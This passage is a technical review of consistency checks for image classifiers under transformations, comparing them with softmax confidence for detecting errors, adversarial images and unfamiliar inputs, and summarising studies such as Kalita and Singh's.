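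In practice the symmetry is often approximate. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) examines networks designed to be equivariant under rotations by multiples of 45 degrees and finds small departures from exact equivariance, which it tentatively attributes to interpolation. A consistency check on one of these networks would therefore report some disagreement, probably mostly because interpolation blends pixels.

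Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025), in *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, study models whose built-in symmetry does not match the task. An invariant classifier must give the same label to every version of an image. If the correct labels of those versions differ, its error rate is at least the combined share of all but the most common label. For example, if a digit classifier ignores half turns, and a certain shape appears upright as a 6 in 70% of cases and upside down as a 9 in 30%, the classifier must get at least 30% of these images wrong. It also assigns the same confidence to both versions, so users cannot tell from the score which one is misclassified. The paper's experiments confirm that such a mismatch can widen the gap between confidence and accuracy.

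A check that uses half turns would not flag any of these digits. An engineer who builds a false symmetry into a network will probably assume the same symmetry when choosing the check, and the results will then reveal neither mistake.

Ordinary networks can also learn to agree with themselves. Engineers often train them on transformed copies of each image (data augmentation). *ValUES* (2024), a study of uncertainty in segmentation models, considers an ideal network that has fitted all of these copies perfectly. Its predictions for the copies of a training image always agree, so disagreement on a new image would suggest that the image differs from the training data. A mistake in the training labels would cause no disagreement, because the network has learned to repeat it on every copy.

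### What agreement is worth in practice

Agreement across transformations can be evidence that a prediction is right. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the transformations change wrong predictions and how often they change correct ones.

In an invented example, a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 images wrong, and mirroring the images changes 60% of the wrong predictions and 5% of the correct ones. The check therefore flags 30 wrong predictions and about 48 correct ones. Of the roughly 922 stable predictions, 20 are wrong, so their error rate is about 2.2%, compared with 5% for all predictions. If mirroring changed only 10% of the wrong predictions, 45 of roughly 948 stable predictions would be wrong, an error rate of about 4.7%.

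| Wrong predictions that flip | Error rate among stable predictions | Error rate among flipped predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2% | 39% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0% | 5.2% | 0% |

In the third row, wrong and correct predictions flip equally often, so the result of the check is not evidence for or against correctness. In the last row, errors are more stable than correct answers, so a stable prediction is slightly more likely to be wrong than an average one.

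Even in the first row, most alarms concern correct predictions, because correct predictions outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1. A flip still proves an error in these cases, but the wrong answer is the one for the mirrored copy.

Finding the right row requires labelled errors of the kind the system will make in use. Fifty such errors give only a rough estimate. If 30 flip, the true flip rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%.

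Adding transformations helps if they catch different errors. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, 50 of them wrong, and each transformation flips 60% of the wrong predictions and 5% of the correct ones. With one transformation, 20 errors stay stable, about 48 correct predictions flip, and the error rate among stable predictions is 2.2%. With three transformations that act independently, only about 3 errors stay stable under all three, and the error rate falls to 0.4%. But if the same 20 errors stay stable under every transformation, while correct predictions still flip independently, the second and third transformations only add false alarms. About 136 correct predictions then flip at least once, and the error rate among stable predictions is 2.4%, slightly worse than with one transformation.

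### What a flip adds to the confidence score

The confidence score may already identify the same mistakes, so these error rates do not yet justify the extra runs. Kalita and Singh asked when stability under mild alterations adds information beyond a classifier's ordinary output, starting with the logits.

In the first example of a classifier, the logits were 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox, a margin of 2. A slight blur changes all three. The list of changes is the logit displacement Δ, and its length ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For dog to overtake cat, the fall in the cat logit and the rise in the dog logit must together close the gap of 2. If the fall is *a* and the rise is *b*, then *a* + *b* is at most √2 times √(*a*² + *b*²), with equality when the two are the same size. A label can therefore flip only if

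margin ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

The smallest displacement that can cause a tie lowers the cat logit by 1 and raises the dog logit by 1. Its length is √2, or about 1.41, and √2 times that length is 2, the gap between the two logits. A displacement of length 1.2 cannot change the label in any direction, because √2 times 1.2 is about 1.7, which is less than the gap. A long displacement may not change the label either. For example, adding 3 to all three logits gives a displacement of length 5.2 but keeps their order the same. The inequality holds for any classifier and any alteration.

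A flip depends on the margin and the displacement. A single run already provides the margin, so extra runs can add information only through the displacement. If many photographs have the same logits of 4, 2 and 1, and the displacements have the same distribution for the misclassified photographs as for the correctly classified ones, observing a displacement does not change the probability of an error. Kalita and Singh prove that in this case no score built from the logits and the stability measures can have a higher AUROC than the best score built from the logits alone.

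The usual confidence score, maximum softmax probability, may not be the best score that can be computed from the logits. A stability measure could therefore outperform it even if the measure adds no information about errors beyond what the logits contain. In that case, a better score computed from the logits would do at least as well without extra runs of the model.

In the base-rate example, wrong predictions might flip 12 times as often as correct ones only because they tend to have smaller margins. The check would then lower the error rate among the predictions it passes, but a threshold on the margin could do the same with much less computation.

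To test for redundancy, Kalita and Singh compared predictions with similar margins. They used seven pretrained networks with newly trained final layers on four image collections, with three random seeds each, for a total of 84 runs. In each run, they sorted the images into ten bins by margin. Within each bin that held at least five correct and five wrong predictions, they measured how well a small displacement identified the correct ones. AUROC averaged 0.515, close to guessing, and exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs. Label stability reached 0.535 within the bins. Correct and wrong predictions moved by similar amounts, and those that flipped mostly had small margins, which fits the weak detection scores that Kalita and Singh report for unaltered images.

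The evidence for redundancy is strong but covers less than the theorem does. The bins hold the margin roughly constant but not the other logits, and the length of a displacement does not measure its direction. All six alterations were mild, and the only rotation was 2 degrees. A quarter turn may affect correct and wrong predictions differently. The condition can also fail when noise or a deliberate attack has inflated the confidence.

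### A certificate of stability

The inequality also implies that a large enough margin rules out a flip. Kalita and Singh used this to build a certificate that requires only one run for each new image.

1. Collect 1,000 calibration images of the kind that the classifier will receive. They need no labels.
2. Run the classifier on each image and its six altered copies. Record *R*, which is √2 times the length of the largest of the six displacements.
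3. Sort the 1,000 values of *R* and take the 951st smallest as the threshold *q*.
4. Certify a new image if its margin is larger than *q*.

If one of the alterations flips a certified image, the inequality implies that the image's *R* is at least its margin, and so greater than *q*. A new image of the same kind has an *R* above *q* at most 5% of the time, so the probability that the rule certifies an image that then flips is at most 5%. This bound doesn't depend on labels, because *R* depends only on how far the logits move.

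The limit held in all 84 runs. On average, the rule certified 23.2% of the images, and 0.02% of all images were certified and then flipped. In the worst run, 0.3% were. The share certified ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for vision transformers on the larger photographs of STL-10. Tightening the limit from 5% to 1% reduced the average share certified to 12.6%.

The 5% limit applies to all images, not just the certified ones. When the rule certifies 23.2% of images, about a fifth of those could flip without violating the guarantee. On CIFAR-10, where the rule certifies 1.2% of images, the guarantee would hold even if every certified image flipped. The measured flip rates are therefore more informative than the guarantee.

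The guarantee also requires new images to resemble the calibration images. When Kalita and Singh applied thresholds from clean CIFAR-10 images to corrupted ones, the rule certified 0.02% to 0.8% of them, compared with 0.1% to 3.3% of clean images in the same runs. None of the certified images flipped, but the theorem does not cover this case.

Certified predictions were correct 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the rest. This makes the certificate a useful filter, but the accuracy is higher because predictions with large margins tend to be correct. The theorem guarantees only that the label will stay the same. The classifier that calls every picture a cat would have all its predictions certified, since its logits never change.

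The remaining 1.1% of certified predictions were wrong despite their large margins. Almost none of these confident errors would flip under the six alterations, so running the copies would be very unlikely to reveal them. Detecting them would require a transformation that moves the logits much further without changing the correct answer.

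## How well the check finds wrong classifications

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a transformation check finds errors that the softmax score misses. In 2018, Bahat and Shakhnarovich improved error detection on three image collections by using transformed copies of the images. In 2026, Kalita and Singh found that agreement between copies was worse than the softmax score at separating right predictions from wrong ones in every family of classifiers they tested. The two studies used the copies in different ways, which partly explains the difference.

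### A detector trained on transformed copies

Bahat and Shakhnarovich used only the inputs and outputs of existing classifiers. Their detector, the small network that judges whether a label is wrong, received class scores from six runs per image, one on the original and five on transformed copies. They trained it on held-out images. To limit its input, they kept only the scores of the classes that ranked highest on the original image. They kept five of the ten classes in STL-10 (30 numbers per image), ten of the 100 in CIFAR-100, and twenty of the 1,000 in ImageNet.

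A detector of this kind could outperform the softmax score even without transformed copies, because it uses the scores of several classes rather than only the highest probability. The researchers therefore also trained a version on the original image's scores alone. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

| Images | Maximum softmax probability | Detector, original only | Detector, original and five copies |
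|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.834 | 0.848 | 0.864 |
| ImageNet | 0.842 | 0.866 | 0.875 |

The softmax figure for ImageNet comes from a follow-up by Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, which used the same classifier. The copies account for 0.033 of the total gain of 0.039 on STL-10, about half of the gain on CIFAR-100, and about a quarter on ImageNet, where most of the gain required only one run of the classifier per image.

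The practical gains are modest. A system can act on only its highest-scoring predictions and choose what share of all predictions to accept. Averaged over all possible shares, the accuracy of the accepted predictions on STL-10 was 88.8% with the softmax score, 89.3% with the detector that used only the original, and 90.5% with the detector that used the copies.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich compared their detector with two more elaborate methods. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random units switched off, reached 0.803 on STL-10. A score based on distances between the network's internal features reached 0.786. The researchers who introduced that score had also retrained the classifier in two ways to suit it, which raised its result to 0.816 and 0.866. The detector with copies did better on both retrained classifiers, at 0.836 and 0.868.

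Without a trained detector, the copies were much less useful. Thresholding the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities for the original and the mirrored copy gave an AUROC of 0.809 on STL-10, about the same as the softmax score. The other four transformations did worse, with the grey-scale copy lowest at 0.708. Yet giving the detector the grey-scale copy's scores raised its AUROC from 0.813 to 0.822. Removing the colour presumably changes the output for many images that the classifier gets right, and a detector can learn to allow for that.

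The 2019 follow-up tested the mirror-image divergence on more classifiers. On ordinary classifiers, the divergence had a slightly higher AUROC than the softmax score (0.814 vs. 0.806 on STL-10, 0.835 vs. 0.834 on CIFAR-100, and 0.852 vs. 0.842 on ImageNet). On classifiers with extra training against manipulated images, it had a lower AUROC than the softmax score (0.801 vs. 0.813 on STL-10 and 0.825 vs. 0.842 on CIFAR-100). The trained detector had the highest AUROC in every case.

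A mirror test can still catch errors in classifiers trained on mirrored images, as many are. Bahat and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with mirrored images and one without, and found no meaningful difference in how well the method caught errors. They explain that such training teaches the network to label each version correctly but does not require it to give both versions the same output. The network can therefore still give different answers for the two versions of an image it has never learned to label correctly.

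### Agreement compared with confidence

Kalita and Singh tested agreement as a standalone score on images from CIFAR-10, STL-10, OCTMNIST (a set of retinal scans) and a collection of scene photographs. Each image had six altered copies: one rotated by 2 degrees, one 10% brighter, one with 10% more contrast, one with faint noise, one slightly blurred and one compressed as a JPEG.

The consistency score is the average of the label stability and one minus the mean change in the maximum softmax probability. If five of the six copies keep the label and the maximum probability changes by 0.06 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.94) / 2, or about 0.89.

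The study covers 201 evaluations in five groups. "Frozen" networks keep their ImageNet weights, and only a new final layer learns the task. The figures are again AUROCs.

| Classifiers | Evaluations | Maximum softmax probability | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
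| Networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen frozen architectures on CIFAR-10 | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Frozen networks with five final layers each | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The consistency score had a lower AUROC than confidence in every group and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. For the frozen convolutional networks, the gap was 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). Consistency had the higher AUROC in 6 of 36 evaluations of the transformers and in 3 of 42 evaluations of the networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10. The 201 evaluations are not independent, because seven of the thirteen architectures also appear in the first two rows, but the direction of the result is still hard to dispute.

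Label stability did especially badly, partly because it is so coarse. The AUROC counts a tie as half a success. A check that reports only whether the label flipped therefore has an AUROC of

½ + (*w* − *r*) / 2

where *w* is the share of wrong predictions that flip and *r* the share of right ones. If mirroring flips 60% of the wrong predictions and 5% of the right ones, as in the earlier invented example, the AUROC is only 0.775. A check can thus be useful as an alarm and still rank predictions poorly. The consistency score takes many more values, so it avoids most of this handicap, but it trailed as well.

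The check is less useful for finding confident errors. In each run, about 600 predictions had a maximum softmax probability of at least 0.90, and roughly 15 of them were wrong. Label stability separated the wrong predictions from the correct ones with an AUROC of 0.508, barely better than chance. The consistency score reached 0.692, but the logit margin reached 0.773 from a single run. Few of these confident predictions have margins small enough for a mild alteration to change the label.

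Kalita and Singh tested whether a poorly designed score explained why the check did worse than the softmax score. They tried three other measures of the change in confidence and varied the weight given to label stability. The best version reached an AUROC of 0.833 for the frozen convolutional networks, still 0.043 below the softmax score. They also combined the softmax score and the margin in a logistic regression, a formula that weights several scores to predict whether an answer is correct. Adding label stability raised the regression's AUROC by 0.001. Adding the change in confidence as well lowered it to 0.001 below its original value.

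The softmax score was also hard to beat in other comparisons where the test images resembled the training images. *Failure detection in medical image classification* tested nine confidence scores on six medical collections, and none of the advanced methods consistently outperformed the softmax score. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), the softmax score had the best AUROC for ordinary errors on both a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

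Average consistency is also a poor way to choose between models. In one test, Kalita and Singh stopped training a final layer after 50 steps. The resulting model had 79% accuracy but only 26% average confidence. Its probabilities were nearly even across the classes, so they hardly changed when the image did. Its mean consistency score was 0.945, close to the 0.955 of a fully trained version that had 92% accuracy and made less than half as many mistakes.

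### What each alteration changed

Kalita and Singh also measured how much each of the six alterations changed the pixel values and how often it flipped the label given by the frozen convolutional networks. The two measures often did not match. On CIFAR-10, the brightness change altered the pixel values about twice as much as JPEG compression did, but it flipped only 2.8% of the labels, while JPEG compression flipped 21.7%. On the scene photographs, the 2-degree rotation altered the pixel values about 20 times as much as the noise did, but it flipped 5.2% of the labels, while the noise flipped 2.0%.

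The audit also showed that the 2-degree rotation left the small retinal scans unchanged. Its flip rate of 0% could look like excellent stability on its own. Every retinal prediction automatically passed one of its six comparisons, so its label stability could not fall below one sixth. Measuring the distance between the input and its copy takes little compute and can identify transformations that change nothing before the model is run.

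An alteration that is mild for one collection can be severe for another. The same faint noise flipped about 2% of the labels on STL-10 and the scene photographs, 6.1% on CIFAR-10 and 21.9% on the retinal scans. So an engineer has to repeat the audit for each new source of images.

Stronger alterations made the check worse at separating errors from correct predictions. Kalita and Singh tested five strengths on the networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, and the AUROC of the consistency score fell from 0.903 at the weakest setting to 0.755 at the strongest. Mild alterations leave many errors stable, but stronger ones presumably destabilise correct predictions too, which adds false alarms faster than it exposes errors. They varied only the strength of the same six alterations, so the test does not rule out a benefit from mirror images or quarter turns, which change an image greatly without degrading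 it.

### Noisy images

Agreement did better than confidence on images with random noise. Kalita and Singh applied the check to CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of artificial corruption at five levels of severity. Across all the corruptions, the consistency score reached an AUROC of 0.828 and the softmax score 0.835. Compared with the logit margin, the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher on the four kinds of random noise and about 0.04 lower on blurred images.

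On noisy images, the networks' average confidence was 38 percentage points above their accuracy. The best check compared the output for the noisy image with the output for a slightly blurred copy. It detected wrong classifications with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin, and needed only two runs of the network.

Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which removes some of the noise and leaves larger shapes mostly intact. Suppose a network confidently labels a grainy photograph of a deer "frog" because it has responded to the grain. A blurred copy has less grain, so the label is likely to change. If the network had labelled the photograph "deer" because of the animal's outline, blurring would have had less effect. Blurring can therefore affect two predictions with the same logits differently, depending on whether they are right. The redundancy theorem does not apply in that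 case.

The advantage is hard to exploit when nobody knows in advance what will go wrong with the images. Kalita and Singh trained a detector on both confidence and consistency, and found that the gain from the consistency features on noisy images depended on the labelled examples in the detector's training data.

| Training data for the combined detector | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
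| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Other corruptions, but no noise | 0.002 |
| Clean images only | 0.009 |

Adding consistency features lowered the detector's AUROC on blurred images by 0.046 when the training data contained no blur. The detector had evidently learned a relation between instability and error that did not hold for blur.

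The blur comparison can still be useful even though the trained combination failed, because it requires no labels. The margin is the better score on clean images, so an engineer would need a reason to prefer the blur comparison, such as a camera system that can detect when it is recording in the dark. The 0.878 may slightly overstate the method's performance, because blur was the best of the six alterations on these images, and someone choosing beforehand might have picked another.

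### Averaging the copies

Averaging the predictions for several altered copies gave a better confidence score than a single run in one group of networks. For the networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh averaged over mirrored and slightly shifted copies and got an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the maximum softmax probability. No other score based on altered copies did better than the maximum softmax probability on these networks. For the thirteen frozen architectures, averaging and the maximum softmax probability both had an AUROC of 0.865, while the share of copies with the same label reached only 0.742.

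Kalita and Singh suggest that averaging can improve the estimate of how likely each class is, while agreement is only another noisy estimate of the same likelihood. Averaging and agreement share some information, because disagreement between the copies lowers the averaged confidence. Uncertainty that all the copies share also lowers it, as with the retinal pixels described earlier.

Averaging can also help when a classifier returns a set of possible labels instead of one. In *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025) built sets that had to contain the true label 95% of the time. On ImageNet the average set contained 5.6 labels. Averaging the predictions for the original, a mirror image and a slightly shifted crop reduced this to 4.9. A plain average over twelve alterations gave 5.3, but learning a weight for each alteration from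 labelled images reduced this to 4.9. The learned weights for blur, reduced sharpness and shearing were consistently zero.

Shanmugam and colleagues found that averaging moves the true class up the ranking even when it starts far from the top, for example from 200th place to 100th. This makes the sets smaller, but the classifier's first choice is still wrong, so smaller sets are not evidence of better error detection.

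Averaging can also greatly reduce accuracy. In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, Medeiros (2026) tested four kinds of model on three collections of medical images, averaging predictions over 50 copies of each image with random flips, small rotations, crops, blur and colour changes. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations. The largest fall was from 87.0% to 55.4%, for a convolutional network on images of bowel tissue. The one improvement, on pictures of skin lesions, was 1.6 percentage points.

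These models had been trained only on unaltered 28-by-28-pixel images, where a small rotation or crop changes a large share of the pixels. The main experiment also left the original image out of the average. With a single altered copy, including the original reduced one network's loss on the tissue images from 37.0 to 8.6 points, but the benefit shrank as more copies were added.

Medeiros attributes much of the damage to batch normalisation, in which a network rescales its internal signals using averages stored during training. Altered images shift those signals, so the stored averages no longer match them. Recomputing the averages from altered images cut one network's loss from 7.2 to 1.3 points on blood cell images, but made results worse on tissue images. Models without batch normalisation also lost up to 8.8 points, so batch normalisation can only be part of the explanation.

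The study measured accuracy and did not test whether averaging ranks errors better, but its results suggest that comparing copies can raise many false alarms. On the tissue images, the accuracy of the worst-affected network fell from about 87% to 44% when it classified one altered copy instead of the original. If the alterations preserve the correct label, the network labelled at least 43 of every 100 images correctly in the original and wrongly in the copy. A transformation check would flag all of these correct predictions, while only 13 of every 100 original predictions were wrong.

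### Why the 2018 and 2026 results differ

The two studies report similar results without a trained detector. In the 2018 study, the best fixed score only matched the softmax score. Kalita and Singh computed a Kullback–Leibler divergence for the networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, and it did not exceed the softmax score either. The results differ mainly for trained combinations, which produced a clear gain in 2018 and almost none in 2026.

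The 2018 detector received much more information than the 2026 logistic regression. It used up to 20 class scores from each of six runs, so it could learn which class's score rose when another's fell. The logistic regression used two numbers, label stability and the average change in confidence, which don't show this detail. The mirror image was the most useful single copy in 2018, but the 2026 consistency score did not include one.

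Some of the 2018 gain may also have come from averaging. A network that receives the class scores for all six versions can learn to average them, and Kalita and Singh improved the confidence score in 2026 by averaging over mirrored and shifted copies. Bahat and Shakhnarovich did not include an averaged confidence score among their baselines, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from averaging and how much from disagreement between the versions.

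The quality of the original confidence score probably matters too. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) studies a detector that needs no transformed copies. It measures how unusual an image's internal features are for the predicted class, after removing the main directions of variation, and combines the result with the softmax score. The features that best identified errors on their own mostly duplicated information already in the softmax score. One design choice improved the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the feature score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with the softmax score.

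Shin and Kim found that their detector helped most where the softmax score ranked errors poorly. For two versions of the same vision transformer, the gain was 0.42 percentage points with the weaker softmax score and 0.08 with the stronger one. The 2018 results fit this pattern. The gain from the copies fell from 0.033 on STL-10 to 0.016 on CIFAR-100 and 0.009 on ImageNet as the softmax AUROC rose from 0.807 to 0.842. But three collections with different classifiers are weak evidence for a trend, and a poor softmax score does not guarantee that agreement will help. On the retinal scans, the softmax score of the frozen convolutional networks had an AUROC of only 0.778, but the consistency score had an even lower one, 0.693.

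## Manipulated and unfamiliar inputs

On noisy images, agreement caught errors that confidence missed because the noise had inflated the softmax score. An adversarial image has a similar effect by design. Someone alters a photograph slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, to make a classifier give a wrong answer.

That wrong answer can have very high confidence. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, ran a range of published attacks on three classifiers. One attack on an ImageNet classifier changed each colour value by about one step out of 255. It succeeded on all 100 test photographs, and the wrong labels had an average confidence of 99.7%, compared with 75% for the classifier's labels on ordinary photographs. The researchers had tuned the attacks for high confidence because a low-confidence answer would be easy to reject.

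### Why a confident wrong answer can be fragile

A simplified classifier shows how tiny changes can have such a large effect. Suppose that the wrong class's lead over the right one, in logits, is a weighted sum of the pixel values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Let every weight be either 0.5 or −0.5. If an attacker raises the values with positive weights by 2/255 and lowers the others by the same amount, the lead grows by

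3,072 × 0.5 × 2/255 ≈ 12

If the right class was originally 5 logits ahead, the attack puts the wrong one 7 ahead, which gives it a probability of 99.9% in a two-class problem. The attack therefore shifts the lead by 12 logits, while random changes to the input of the same size would mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.2.

The attack works only because thousands of small changes match the signs of the weights. Blurring cancels many of these changes, as it does random noise. Rotating the image moves them to positions where the weights may have different signs, so their effects no longer add up. Larger shapes, such as the outline of a dog, survive both operations. This fragility is common but not inevitable, because real networks are not linear and an attacker can design changes that survive a transformation.

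### The first detectors, 2017 to 2019

Feature squeezing was an early form of the transformation check. Xu and colleagues removed detail from an image, ran the classifier again and compared the two outputs. They either reduced the number of colour levels or smoothed the image, for example by replacing each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood.

Squeezing can undo attacks on images of handwritten digits. Most pixels in these images are close to black (0) or white (1), so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 barely changes a normal digit. If an attack raises a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, rounding still sets it to 0. Against one attack that had reduced accuracy to zero, rounding restored it to 100%. Rounding doesn't help when an attack changes a few pixels from black to white, but median smoothing removes many of these isolated specks. On CIFAR-10, smoothing raised accuracy on attacked images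 from 2% to 77% but lowered accuracy on normal images from 95% to 89%.

To turn this into a detector, the researchers summed the absolute differences between the two probability vectors, giving a score from 0 to 2. They computed this score for several squeezers, kept the largest, and set the threshold to flag at most 5% of the normal images used to choose it. The CIFAR-10 threshold was 1.14, so the detector flagged an image only if a squeezer moved at least 57% of the probability from some classes to others.

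The best combinations detected 98% of successful attacks on digits and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with false-alarm rates of around 5%. The CIFAR-10 figure is an average across attacks, and the detector caught nearly every image from the most elaborate ones but only 21% from the simplest.

None of the attackers in these tests knew about the detector. Xu and colleagues left the study of attackers who adapt to it for later work, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that Xu's group did not consider squeezing alone a reliable defence.

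In 2019, Bahat and colleagues tested their mirror-image divergence on attacked images. It separated clean ImageNet images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.852 for detecting ordinary ImageNet errors. Enlarging the image by 5% instead of mirroring it worked almost as well, at 0.964, and combining several transformations brought no clear improvement. When the attackers aimed for more confident wrong answers, detection by the softmax score fell to chance or below, while detection by the divergence remained close to perfect.

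The researchers also tested attackers who knew the detector and wanted a particular wrong label. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, only 2% of uninformed attacks escaped detection, but informed attackers escaped in 93% to 100% of cases with changes that were still hard to see. When the researchers focused the comparison on the few highest-ranking classes, informed attackers still escaped in 53% to 84% of cases, but the required changes became visible. When the comparison used the mirror image, the average distortion was about ten times that of the uninformed attack. But visible changes only protect a system if someone looks at the images, and attackers who would accept any wrong label could still keep the changes inconspicuous.

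### A test with predictions written in advance

Kalita and Singh returned to the question in 2026 with 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Before running the experiment, they predicted that consistency would beat the softmax score and the logit margin on attacked images. They used a standard attack that did not account for the check, at three budgets, or limits on how much the attacker may change any colour value. The AUROC here is the chance that a clean image scores higher than an attacked one.

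| Score | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency score, all six alterations | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency score, faint noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Distance from training features, one run | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Movement of internal features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The prediction held in all 42 runs at every budget. A softmax AUROC of 0.370 means that the attacked image had the higher confidence in 63% of pairs. At the largest budget, the figure was almost 98%. Treating high confidence as suspicious would give an AUROC of 0.977 against this attack, but it would also reject the classifier's best predictions on ordinary images, and an attacker could avoid detection by aiming for a moderate score.

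The results for faint noise fit the simplified example, in which random changes leave the attacker's pattern almost intact. Under noise alone, attacked images were more stable than clean ones at the two larger budgets. Agreement across all six alterations also became less useful as the budget grew, presumably because stronger attacks produced margins too large for mild alterations to overcome.

The best score was based on internal features instead of final outputs. Kalita and Singh took the list of numbers that represents the image just before the network's last layer and measured how much it changed under the same six alterations. This may work better because the features can change a lot while a top probability near 1 barely changes. Unlike a check on outputs, this method requires access to the inside of the network.

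### Attackers who know about the check

An attacker who knows the check can evade it. When Kalita and Singh tested this on four of the networks, the AUROC for detecting attacked images fell to 0.09 at a budget of 4/255 and 0.05 at 8/255, so the attacked images looked more stable than the clean ones. But only 6% of these attacks at the smaller budget and 9% at the larger one changed the label, compared with 98% and 100% of attacks that ignored the check.

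Most of the images that evaded detection were harmless because the classifier still gave its original answer. Among the attacked images, wrong predictions remained less stable than correct ones, and the consistency score separated the two with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.82.

This does not show that the check is secure. A less cautious version of the attack succeeded 70% of the time at the 4/255 budget and still reduced detection from 0.81 to 0.67, so an attacker is not limited to a 6% success rate. Even 6% may be enough for someone who can keep trying. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one wrong label is about 95%, although the check might still flag it.

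The experiment also tested only one kind of informed attack. Kalita and Singh do not claim robustness, because a stronger attack might avoid the trade-off, as informed attackers had already done against the original mirror test in 2019. A low success rate for one attack is an upper limit for that attack only, and is little evidence of how well another would do.

### A conformal test for unfamiliar inputs

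An unfamiliar input is unlike the training data even though nobody has tampered with it, and the model may have no sensible answer to give. A classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, for example, has no correct label for a photograph of a house number. The aim is then to recognise that the image belongs to none of those classes.

*iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) treats an unusually large departure from equivariance as a sign that an input is unfamiliar, because what a network has learned about rotated cats and trucks may not carry over to rotated house numbers.

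One test for unfamiliar images uses a separate network that receives an original image and a transformed copy and estimates the transformation. If the network has learned how familiar images change under transformation, its estimates should be accurate for those images and worse for others.

1. Train the network on 90% of the familiar images and keep the rest for calibration.
2. For each calibration image, draw several transformations at random. Each combines a change of scale, a rotation by a multiple of 90 degrees and small shifts of the corners.
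3. Measure the squared error of the network's estimate for each transformation and add the errors into one score.
4. Draw fresh transformations for the new image in the same way and compute its score.
5. Count how many of the *k* calibration scores are at least as large as the new one, and compute the p-value, (count + 1) / (*k* + 1).
6. Raise an alarm if the p-value is below the chosen limit ε.

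If 29 of 1,000 calibration images score at least as high as the new image, the p-value is 30/1,001, or about 0.03, which raises an alarm at a limit of 0.05.

The limit also bounds the false-alarm rate. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, ignoring ties. An alarm requires one of the top 50 places, which has a probability of 50/1,001, just under 5%. Dolgov used the same counting rule for cones of orientations. It works here because every image gets its own random transformations from the same distribution. Reusing a favourable set for the calibration images alone would break the symmetry between them and the new image.

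The proof bounds the false-alarm rate but does not guarantee that the test will detect anything. If the scores were random numbers, the bound would still hold, but the test would catch only about 5% of unfamiliar images. Its power depends on how much worse the network does on these images, which only experiments can measure.

Kaur and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and tested five other collections. The figures are AUROCs for separating familiar from unfamiliar images.

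| Unfamiliar images | Maximum softmax probability | One transformation | Five | Twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.879 | 0.929 | 0.957 | 0.965 |
| LSUN | 0.899 | 0.795 | 0.860 | 0.879 |
| ImageNet | 0.873 | 0.822 | 0.880 | 0.896 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.831 | 0.726 | 0.780 | 0.799 |
| Places365 | 0.835 | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

More transformations helped because an unfamiliar image may look normal under one but is less likely to look normal under many. The results still varied widely between datasets. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the test with twenty transformations caught 97% of the house numbers, compared with 56% for the softmax score. On CIFAR-100, whose small photographs of objects resemble those of CIFAR-10, both methods caught only about half.

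The image test uses an estimate of the transformation, which doesn't come from the classifier, so it checks the input more than the classifier's answer. An experiment on sound recordings was closer to an ordinary transformation check. The researchers masked parts of each recording and compared a sound classifier's outputs for the original and the masked copies. With twenty copies, the average AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.55 for the softmax score, so both were poor detectors.

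They used the squared difference between the outputs because the Kullback–Leibler divergence had performed relatively poorly. The divergence can be low for unfamiliar inputs too, because nearly even probabilities, like those from Kalita and Singh's under-trained model, barely change when the input changes.

### Mixed results for ordinary classifiers

Kalita and Singh also tested their 14 networks on house numbers and CIFAR-100 images. As they predicted, consistency did not beat the softmax score on CIFAR-100 or the best established detectors on house numbers.

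| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Consistency score, all six alterations | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Consistency score, faint noise only | 0.910 | 0.846 |
| Movement of internal features | 0.768 | 0.811 |

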